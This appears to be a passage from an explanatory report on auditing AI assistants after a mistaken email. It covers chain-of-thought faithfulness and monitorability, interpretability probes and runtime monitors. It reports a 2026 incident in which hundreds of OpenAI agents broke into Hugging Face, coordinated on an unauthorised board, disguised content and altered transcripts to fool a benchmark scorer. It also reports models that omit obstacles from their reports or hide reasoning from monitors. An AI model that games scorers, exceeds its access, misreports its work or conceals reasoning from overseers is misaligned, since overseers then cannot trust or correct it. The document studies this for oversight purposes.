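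Zheng and colleagues think part of the problem is that models fail to report what they have already detected. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of seven small open models. With the largest model, the best prompt found 14.3% of the steps in the short logs, while the probe found 47.6%. The probes learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark, so they may partly have learned what a labelled error looks like there. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which an owner who uses a hosted model doesn't have.

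### Two reconstructions of the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 required investigators to reconstruct events on a much larger scale. They worked first at Hugging Face and later at OpenAI, where the agents ran.

Hugging Face published its first account of the incident, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task it would have expected to take days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

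This analysis established much of what had happened, but Hugging Face still didn't know who was behind the attack or which model had powered it. The connection to OpenAI emerged four days later, from contact between the two companies rather than from reading logs. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in.

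Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers 9 to 13 July and includes the roughly 17,600 actions that the company could recover, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Much of the evidence came from a machine that the agents had used as a base and that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. It matched those logs with its own and used models to decode most of the content the agents had disguised. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and "went nowhere", so investigators had to pick out the minority that mattered.

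Based on these actions, Hugging Face believed the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks that OpenAI had been testing them on.

The investigators at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face's timeline describes "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after meeting on an unauthorised message board. The investigators could see this because they had the board's messages and the agents' chains of thought, which would not appear in the victim's own logs.

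Their report describes its limits in unusual detail. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and each visit changed their understanding. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can miss agents that used the board without taking part in the attack. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300.

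To check how much was still missing from their set of transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Some communication took place outside the main board, though the investigators believe this was a small share.

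The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct when each action happened. Errors in those reconstructed times would matter for determining whether an agent read a message before or after it acted. The researchers also used an AI classifier to sort messages by purpose, but it was so unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that they merged the two categories.

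Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. The investigators found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and they expect that others remain. They also noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on this model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

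Misunderstandings could last a long time even with this help. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others.

The investigators also could not test their explanations by replay, because they could not query the internal OpenAI model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it. The investigators' account of why the agents joined the attack therefore rests mainly on what the agents wrote at the time.

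OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, and Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others. They state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They add in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers have to take some of this on trust because the transcripts are not public.

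### What an ordinary owner would lack

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied for free. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could go back for more data when the first set proved too narrow. The bookkeeper has no comparable budget, and nobody at her model provider is likely to explain how her assistant's records were produced.

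Her case is also far smaller. If the runs behind Thursday's email total 50 steps, she or a technically minded friend could read them in an afternoon. Zhang and colleagues' annotators needed about half an hour per log, though they were experts and still had doubts. Testing what she finds would be harder. She would need a copy of the mailbox and memory as they were on Thursday morning, a harness that can run without sending real mail, and the same version of the model. If the provider has since replaced that version, a replay would show how a different model behaves.

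The bookkeeper also has records from only one side, whereas Hugging Face could compare its own logs with those from the agents' base, and the findings of the two investigations could later be checked against each other. She might ask the supplier for the original message, including any hidden text, but the supplier may not cooperate if the message was an attack. If she uses another company's model to read the transcripts, she sends that company her clients' mail. Running a model on her own machine would avoid that, but a model small enough to run there may be worse at finding the step.

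### Identifying the author without a log

Attribution is even harder if the log is missing or doesn't say which agent wrote what. For example, the bookkeeper may have only a final report that several agents worked on. Implicit execution tracing, a technique for such cases, slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, according to a secret key for that agent. Someone who holds the keys can later test each passage for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote it and where one agent took over from another.

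The patterns must be added before anything goes wrong, and this requires control over how the model generates text. An owner who rents a model usually doesn't have that control. Even a correct result would identify only the author of a passage, and the bookkeeper already knows that the sub-agent sent Thursday's email.

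## Whether the model's stated reasoning explains its actions

Suppose the bookkeeper has traced the account number to Tuesday's memory entry. She may still want to know why the main assistant took it for the account the supplier had asked about. She would naturally look at the model's reasoning, but people use that phrase for three different things, and she will probably see only one.

The computation inside the network produces the tool call. It consists of a vast number of arithmetic operations on values called activations, which a person can't read as text. The chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model takes it as input while writing the rest, but it isn't guaranteed to mention the other influences. The explanation is whatever reaches the owner, such as a summary of the chain of thought or a chat message saying why the assistant sent an email.

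Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. A summary may drop hedging and self-corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If Thursday's chain of thought included "this may be a client's account, but the task is to send refund details", a summary might read "found the account for the refund", omitting the doubt that the bookkeeper most needs to know about. Li and colleagues did not measure how often summaries do this.

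### What the model providers let an owner see

The bookkeeper's harness calls a model on another company's servers, and that company decides what to return. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. The harness can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent models omit the summary and return an empty reasoning field. The customer pays for the full reasoning whether or not the harness requests a summary.

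OpenAI has a similar policy for the models it hosts. It withholds the raw reasoning and sends a summary only on request, and some customers may first have to verify their organisation. It also reports how much reasoning the model produced. The bookkeeper could therefore learn that the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it sent the email, but couldn't read any of them.

Both companies can also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the harness stores and sends back so that the model can continue from it. An owner who keeps these copies has the full reasoning but can't read it. The provider could presumably decrypt it for an investigator, but Anthropic describes the copy only as a way to continue a conversation and to check that Claude wrote the reasoning.

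In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who host its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to return the raw chain of thought unless a request excludes it.

| Model | Raw chain of thought | Summary | What the harness can store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Never | By default, if reasoning is on | The summary and an encrypted copy |
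| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 and later | Never | On request | An encrypted copy, and the summary if requested |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Never | On request, if the model supports it | An encrypted copy in some modes, and the summary if requested |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, run by the owner | Yes | Not needed | Everything |

The harness makes this choice with each request, so changing the setting on Friday won't recover Thursday's summaries.

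She could ask the assistant why it sent the email. The model would write a new explanation from whatever is in its prompt on Friday, which may no longer include Thursday's reasoning. Several recent Claude models may also refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply. Some of them write short progress updates between tool calls, but Anthropic says these are notes for the person watching, not reasoning.

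An assistant's report on its own work can leave things out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A columnist at the Japanese trade site @IT complained that the steps an agent shows on screen disappear before anyone can follow them, and users can't retrieve them afterwards.

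### Testing whether the reasoning mentions what mattered

Researchers can't check a chain of thought against a readable version of the computation, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a line saying that an expert favours answer C.
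3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

If a hint changes 30 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of them, the faithfulness rate is 40%. The test detects only one kind of omission, so reasoning that acknowledges the hint may still misdescribe everything else that affected the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed models' answers without being mentioned in their written reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out these hints was longer than reasoning that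 mentioned them, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not a sign of honesty. The study also tested models that had learned in training to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored. Their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

Young then ran the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. He used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, which matches asking every model each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included a hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Switching an assistant to a different model may therefore make its stated reasoning much more or much less useful as evidence, even if the owner's logging stays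 the same.

When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a small difference between two models' rates means little.

The difference between the chain of thought and the final answer was much larger. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the answers. Young thinks models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. Answers are also shorter and often don't say how the model arrived at them, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, an owner who has only the chat sees the text that is less likely to mention what influenced the answer.

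Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. On Thursday, the memory entry would have looked helpful, so if the same pattern holds for assistants, the assistant could easily have used it without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the summary mentions the entry, the bookkeeper can treat that as a lead to check, but she shouldn't rule out the entry as a cause because the summary omits it.

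These tests used exam questions, though, and a model can often answer an exam question without writing anything down first.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues argued for reading chains of thought in a 2025 position paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their argument depends on how hard the task is. A model can change its answer from B to C internally and leave no trace in the text. But if it can't reconcile forty invoices internally, it has to write down intermediate results and work from them, so someone who reads the text sees part of the actual work.

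Young describes earlier tests in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. How much this changed the model's answer varied considerably between tasks, so the written reasoning seems to influence the answer substantially in some tasks and very little in others.

Supporters of this view also ask only for monitorability, a weaker requirement than full faithfulness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A monitor can be a person or another model. If an assistant writes "the owner wouldn't approve this, so I'll do it before she wakes up", a monitor can stop the action even if the text leaves out other influences on the decision.

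*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a condition for this to work. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the action. The important quantity is

I(Z; O | X)

which measures how much the chain of thought tells a reader about the action beyond what the prompt already does. If the sub-agent wrote "I will handle this request carefully" before every email, good or bad, the quantity would be zero and a monitor might as well read only the prompt. A positive value is necessary but not sufficient, because a real monitor may fail to use the information that is there.

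The formula suits a monitor that has to predict or catch an action better than it suits an auditor. It assumes that the prompt and the action together determine whether something went wrong. The bookkeeper's auditor already has both but lacks the reason for the action.

Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, said the work would have been much harder without chains of thought.

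Even the supporters consider this a temporary advantage. The 2025 paper, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, called it "fragile". *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training can weaken it. Developers may penalise a model for what monitors find in its reasoning, which can teach it to leave those things out. The reasoning may accidentally reach the program that grades the answers. Even if it doesn't, the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on the answer can change the reasoning.

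On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

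That fits the argument from difficulty, but it doesn't help the bookkeeper much, because copying an account number into an email takes almost no reasoning. OpenAI researchers who followed the training of two earlier models, o3 and GPT-5.1, found that monitorability held up on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the reasoning text became shorter and monitorability fell.

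A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more work without writing anything. Press reports that OpenAI had used this technique in Astra alarmed safety researchers. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several of them worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

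*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports early measurements from two small models. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did much worse than monitors that could read its reasoning. In the smaller model, the actions-only monitor's score on a legal judgement task fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight. In tests designed to make the models conceal things, the reasoning-only monitor's score fell with more loops on one group of tasks but stayed fairly stable on the other five. The written reasoning in these models therefore still gave monitors useful information when loops were added, but the models are tiny compared with Astra.

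### Reasoning spread over several calls

All of these tests cover one model answering one request. Thursday's email came from at least three model calls on two days, and each call would have had its own chain of thought. Suppose Tuesday's memory entry reads "new account for payments", followed by the number but not the client's name.

| Call | What its chain of thought might contain | What it lacks |
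|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, morning summary | A client has sent new bank details, which are worth saving | Any reason to think about suppliers |
| Thursday, main assistant | The supplier needs an account for a refund, and memory lists one | Whose account it is |
| Thursday, sub-agent | The task gives a recipient and an account number to send | Where the number came from |

Each of these chains of thought could be completely faithful, and none would explain why the email went wrong. It went wrong because Tuesday's call left out a name and Thursday's calls didn't check whose account it was. A monitor that reads one call at a time would find nothing to object to. The auditor has to compare all three, and to do that she needs records of what passed from one call to the next.

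If individual calls give unfaithful reasoning, longer chains make the problem worse. Suppose each of three calls depends on one important factor, and the reasoning mentions that factor as often as in Young's hint tests. The reasoning would mention all three factors in about 73% of cases (0.899³) with the most faithful model Young tested, and in about 6% (0.397³) with the least faithful. This assumes the omissions are independent, and the rates for real assistants may be quite different.

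Later calls also don't always include the reasoning behind earlier ones. The sub-agent receives a task description without the reasoning that led to it. Within a single conversation, whether a model receives its earlier reasoning depends on the provider and the model. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 don't. Newer ones may, but OpenAI removes the reasoning if the harness switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes reasoning if the harness has edited anything before it, such as an earlier tool result.

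Anthropic has similar rules. Switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning, but on Anthropic's own service, switching the other way keeps it. An assistant that uses a cheap model for heartbeats and a stronger one for invoices could therefore lose its earlier reasoning several times a day.

None of this deletes summaries that the harness has already stored. But the next call may include the assistant's actions without the reasoning behind them. If the owner then asks for an explanation, the model has to infer one from the visible record, much as she would. OpenAI's service can report which reasoning it removed and why. A harness that logged these reports would at least show an auditor where the model lost access to its earlier reasoning.

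### What an auditor could learn from inside the model

Interpretability methods analyze the model's activations, so in principle they don't depend on what the model wrote. The most common tool is the probe, the kind of classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained to find faulty steps.

Li and colleagues studied a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters that had analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They fed the model its own earlier reasoning and trained probes to tell whether that reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected only what the model was reading, which would be weak evidence of how it had reached its answer.

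Li and colleagues therefore replaced the pattern of activity that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability with its average value, and let the model answer again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. When they did the same with each of five random patterns, between 5 and 11 verdicts changed. This is evidence, though not overwhelming, that the pattern influences the answer (p = 0.051). An auditor could conclude from it that something related to the stated step mattered, but not that the model had reasoned as it claimed.

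The same study shows that a monitor can do badly even when it has all the relevant text. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its rating exactly matched the human label in 42% of cases, while rating every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across the responses of three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, a model claimed that null characters in a text string would cause a memory overflow. The functions in question stop at the first null character, and two human reviewers rejected the claim, but all three jurors accepted it. An owner who asks a second model whether her assistant's reasoning makes sense could get similarly unreliable answers.

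In their other experiment, which used hints from a supposed authority, Li and colleagues tried seven methods to find a compact mechanism inside the model that made it follow the hint. None isolated one. The mechanism may be spread over much of the network, or the methods may have missed a compact one. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but so could a simple rule that looked only at the final answer, so the experiment did not show that the chain of thought helped the monitor.

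On present evidence, interpretability may give an auditor a warning that some known kind of behaviour is likely, or a measurement of how much one internal pattern affects the output, but she can't expect a finding like "the model confused a client with a supplier". To get either the warning or the measurement, she needs access to the model's weights and activations and the computing power to run it repeatedly.

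For a hosted model, only the provider has this access. OpenAI already uses probes in its monitoring, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The probes screen much of the activity first and are designed to flag too much. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can follow suspicious cases across several sessions' worth of text. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag for review, to find what they miss.

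The system looks for problems such as deception and unauthorised access on behalf of OpenAI's response teams. It might not flag an assistant that mixed up two accounts while trying to be helpful. An owner who runs an open-weight model could hire an expert to probe it, but the expert would first need labelled examples of the mistake, and the bookkeeper has only one.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

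Part of the disagreement comes from treating results from different tests as answers to the same question. Hint tests measure whether a model's reasoning omits a known influence, while monitor tests measure whether someone can catch bad behaviour by reading that reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that success on one doesn't establish the other. They want researchers who make a claim about oversight to state which property it concerns, which text or activations they examined, and which steps of the argument they tested or assumed. To claim that users can see why an assistant acted, researchers would need evidence that the chain of thought reflects the computation, that the summary preserves the relevant part, and that users can interpret what they read. Nobody has yet shown all of this for a single deployed assistant.

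Better reporting by developers would help with the parts that outsiders can't test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators show problems, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the 2025 position paper had already recommended that developers report monitorability. OpenAI published results for Astra, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

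For always-on assistants, the most useful experiment would combine the hint test with chained calls. Researchers could plant a known cause, such as a misleading memory entry, in several hundred multi-agent runs. One group of auditors would see only the actions and the content passed between calls. A second group would also see the provider's summaries, and a third the raw chains of thought. All three groups would have to name the planted cause.

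If the third group did no better than the first, owners would lose little by ignoring stated reasoning and concentrating on action records. If it did much better but the second group didn't, the summaries would be leaving out most of the useful information, and providers could fix that by disclosing more. Anyone with enough computing power could run the experiment on open-weight models now. Running it on the hosted models that most owners are likely to rent would require the provider's cooperation.

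## How many behaviours are possible and what can be checked beforehand

The bookkeeper may never learn why the model mistook a client's account for the one the supplier had asked about. But she could try to find out whether the assistant could make the same mistake again before she lets it send more email. How much she can find out depends mostly on the kind of rule she wants to check and how much freedom the model has.

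### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Suppose she has given the assistant 30 rules, such as "summarise my mail at 07:00" and "answer routine payment questions". She can read each one and decide whether it is sensible. But Thursday's email may have come from a combination of two sensible rules, one that saved a client's details and one that answered suppliers. Thirty rules make 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2) and 4,060 groups of three. A 31st rule would add 30 pairs and 435 groups of three.

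The order in which events are handled also matters. If two sessions each have ten events waiting, and each handles its own events in order, the two queues can interleave in 184,756 ways. A third queue of ten raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. Most of these orders lead to the same result because most events don't affect each other, but it is hard to know which ones do. Tuesday's summary and Thursday's refund question looked unrelated, but one read from memory that the other had written to.

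The model's choices add more possible behaviours. With 20 tools available at each of 10 steps, it can produce 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³. Testing one per second would take roughly 325,000 years. This count treats every use of the mail tool as the same action, but a 100-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10³⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a correct email and an incorrect one may differ by only one digit in an account number.

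OpenClaw gives an idea of the scale of a real assistant. Except for the number of skills, the numbers below are counts of the entries in OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, *Hook event types and context*, *Hook reference* and its page on logging settings. The number of skills comes from *MacAgentBench* (2026), which captured a prompt that OpenClaw sent to a model.

| Feature | Number |
|---|---|
| Chat commands | 50 core, 65 with those for linked channels and bundled plugins |
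| Events that can start an internal hook | 15 |
| Points where a plugin can observe or change what happens | 42 |
| Settings for auditing, logging, diagnostics and telemetry | 28 |
| Skills listed in the prompt | 53 |

The 28 settings are a small part of the total. OpenClaw's *Configuration reference* also covers channels, agents, models, plugins, the browser and more, with many of the details on other pages. Even with only two possible values each, the 28 settings would allow 268 million configurations, though few of these would change what the assistant sends to a supplier. The 53 skills make 1,378 pairs, and the owner can add more skills from marketplaces, which offer over a million according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

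The tools available to an OpenClaw agent can change with the channel, the sender or the model, and the /tools command shows which ones it can use in the current conversation. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined a version of OpenClaw from June, found that tools accept input in a defined format but return text or images, and that one agent gives another its task as free text. A checker therefore can't list everything a sub-agent might receive.

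### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a small program can be hard to check. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever email bank details. Suppose a company sold such a checker. Given a program P with no access to mail, someone could write a second program that runs P and then emails the bank details. The second program would send the email only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether P finishes. The same method would work for every other program, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

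The theorem still allows many kinds of checking. A checker can sometimes answer "don't know", reject some harmless programs to be on the safe side, or accept only programs in a form that is easy to analyse, such as a fixed list of steps without open-ended loops. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to an assistant on a real computer. The computer's memory is finite, so someone could in principle go through every state the assistant can reach, although in practice there are too many.

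Engineers can also prove some rules without analysing the model. Suppose the harness is designed to refuse any email to an address that isn't on the owner's contact list. To prove that it does, an engineer can assume that the model might output anything and show that the harness still refuses every such email. The proof covers all 10¹³ sequences, whatever text they contain, and remains valid if the provider replaces the model. But it can't establish anything that depends on the model's judgement, such as whether an email answers the supplier's question.

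### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Code like this is a monitor, which watches a run and stops it before a forbidden step. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that every rule a monitor can enforce is a safety property. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the run? |
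|---|---|
| No email to an address outside the contact list | Yes, by checking each email |
| No email after the assistant has opened an attachment from a stranger | Yes, if it remembers what the assistant has opened |
| Every client's question gets an answer eventually | No, because an answer could always still come |
| The meeting times offered don't depend on why the owner is busy | No, because a violation shows only when someone compares two runs |

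With a 24-hour deadline, a monitor could detect a breach of the third rule, but stopping the assistant would not produce an answer.

The fourth rule comes from Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. Their example is an assistant that arranges meetings and may share when its user is free. It may not let the reason for a busy slot, such as a confidential interview, influence the times it offers. They state the rule for any two runs *t* and *t*′:

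if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′))

Here low is the request and other public input, hi is the private information the assistant can read, and D picks out the part of hi the assistant may use, in this case which slots are free. obs is what the assistant discloses, and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the times offered. So if two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must offer the same times.

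A monitor that sees only one run cannot check whether it agrees with other runs. Any run on its own complies with a rule that runs must agree, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm at all and will miss every violation, however capable it is. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing guardrails and found none that compares runs. They also asked nine language models to judge the steps of two runs that together broke such a rule. The models approved almost every step when shown the steps one at a time, but flagged the problem when shown both runs.

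A monitor can avoid the problem by accepting false alarms. For example, it could block every message the assistant tries to send after reading the private calendar, but then the assistant couldn't arrange meetings. Alternatively, the owner could make two copies of the calendar that differ only in why she is busy, run the assistant on both, and compare the offers. A model's answers vary between runs, so she would need many runs on each copy, and she could still mistake a small leak for chance variation.

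A rule that a monitor can enforce in theory may still fail because of where the developer puts the check. If a plugin's check on a tool call crashes or takes longer than 15 seconds, OpenClaw blocks the call. Plugins can also check an outgoing message just before delivery, but if that check fails in the same way, OpenClaw by default logs the failure and skips the check, so the message can still go out. OpenClaw advises developers to use a check that blocks on failure for any rule that must hold.

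Two plugins can also interfere with each other. When one changes something, plugins that run after it generally still see the original. If one plugin replaces an email's recipient and a second then checks the recipient against the contact list, the second might approve the original address even though the email will go to the new one. A developer who tested each plugin alone would find nothing wrong.

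### How well people predict simpler rules

The closest earlier evidence on ordinary users concerns trigger-action rules. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") let people connect apps and household devices with rules like "if it starts to rain, close the windows". These rules resemble an assistant's event hooks, except that they don't use a language model to choose the action.

Brackenbury and colleagues, in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), identified ten kinds of mistake in trigger-action rules. One is writing a rule that turns something on but forgetting the rule that turns it off. They showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of which contained a mistake, and asked what would happen. For most of the ten kinds, people found it harder to predict the outcome correctly when the mistake was present, which is when a correct prediction would have helped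 them most.

Automated checkers can find problems that appear only in combination. In *Soteria* (2018), Celik, McDaniel and Tan checked 65 apps for SmartThings, a home automation system, against 35 properties. Nine apps violated at least one property on their own. When the researchers combined apps, as a household would, they found eleven violations that no app had shown alone. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019) applied a checker called iRuler to IFTTT rules and found possible harmful interactions in 66% of simulated households.

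Counts of risky rules can overstate the danger. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich et al., 2017) reported that about half of 19,323 IFTTT rules might leak private information or let an untrusted source trigger something important. *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb et al., 2020) examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed and found that far fewer posed a realistic risk. A check of the rules alone can't reveal, for example, that the "public" folder belongs to a couple who share everything.

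These checkers work because each rule has a definite trigger and action. The instruction "deal with routine payment questions" has neither, because the model decides each time what counts as routine. Checkers for assistants therefore tend to examine the parts that stay fixed. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that existing scanners for OpenClaw skills assess each skill individually, not the agent that uses them. VeriGrey is a testing tool that runs the whole agent and searches for inputs that make it misbehave. If it finds one, the owner gets a concrete example of a failure, but finding none doesn't show that none exist.

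### What a clean set of tests is worth

Suppose the bookkeeper runs the assistant 300 times on test mail and it never discloses the wrong details. If the true failure rate per run is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the failure rate were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence.

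A failure rate of 1% might be tolerable for someone who uses an assistant twice a week. At 48 wake-ups a day, it would mean about one failure every two days. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but her tests can't show that. To lower the upper limit to one failure a year, she would need about 52,500 clean runs, which would take three years at 48 a day.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will resemble them. Suppose her 300 tests used each of 30 emails ten times. If the model always treats the same email in the same way, she has done only 30 separate tests, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. If the failure occurs only when two invoices arrive together, which happens once a month, a week of ordinary mail may not include a case that would trigger it.

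In OpenClaw, one run can affect the next. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study of thirteen OpenClaw agents, notes that an agent keeps the same session across scheduled runs until the session fills up and the harness compacts it. The researchers recorded every compaction because it might change an agent's behaviour independently of what they were testing. So 300 runs in one long session are closer to one long test than to 300 independent ones, and tests in fresh sessions may be a poor guide to how an assistant behaves after running for a month.

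The assistant itself can also change. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw agents can modify the files that define their character and skills. The prompt that MacAgentBench captured also lists a tool for changing OpenClaw's settings or updating the program. So the bookkeeper might test one assistant in March and have a different one by May, without changing anything herself. Attackers add to the problem because they choose their messages deliberately. If one wording in a million gets past the model, testing 300 ordinary emails won't reveal it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

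### Making the assistant small enough to check

The bookkeeper could give the assistant less to do instead of testing it more. The strictest way is a fixed workflow, in which ordinary code decides the steps and the model does only one of them. For an invoice, the code might open the attachment and have the model extract the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date. The code would then look up the supplier, fill in a standard reply and send it. If a step fails, the workflow stops and notifies her. The workflow can end in only six ways, success or a failure at one of the five steps, and she can go through them all in an afternoon.

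The model can still make mistakes here, and text hidden in an invoice might lead it to extract the wrong amount. But it can't open a client's file, because the workflow has no step for that, and the standard reply has no space for an account number. A supplier who asks which account to use for a refund would have to wait for her to answer personally.

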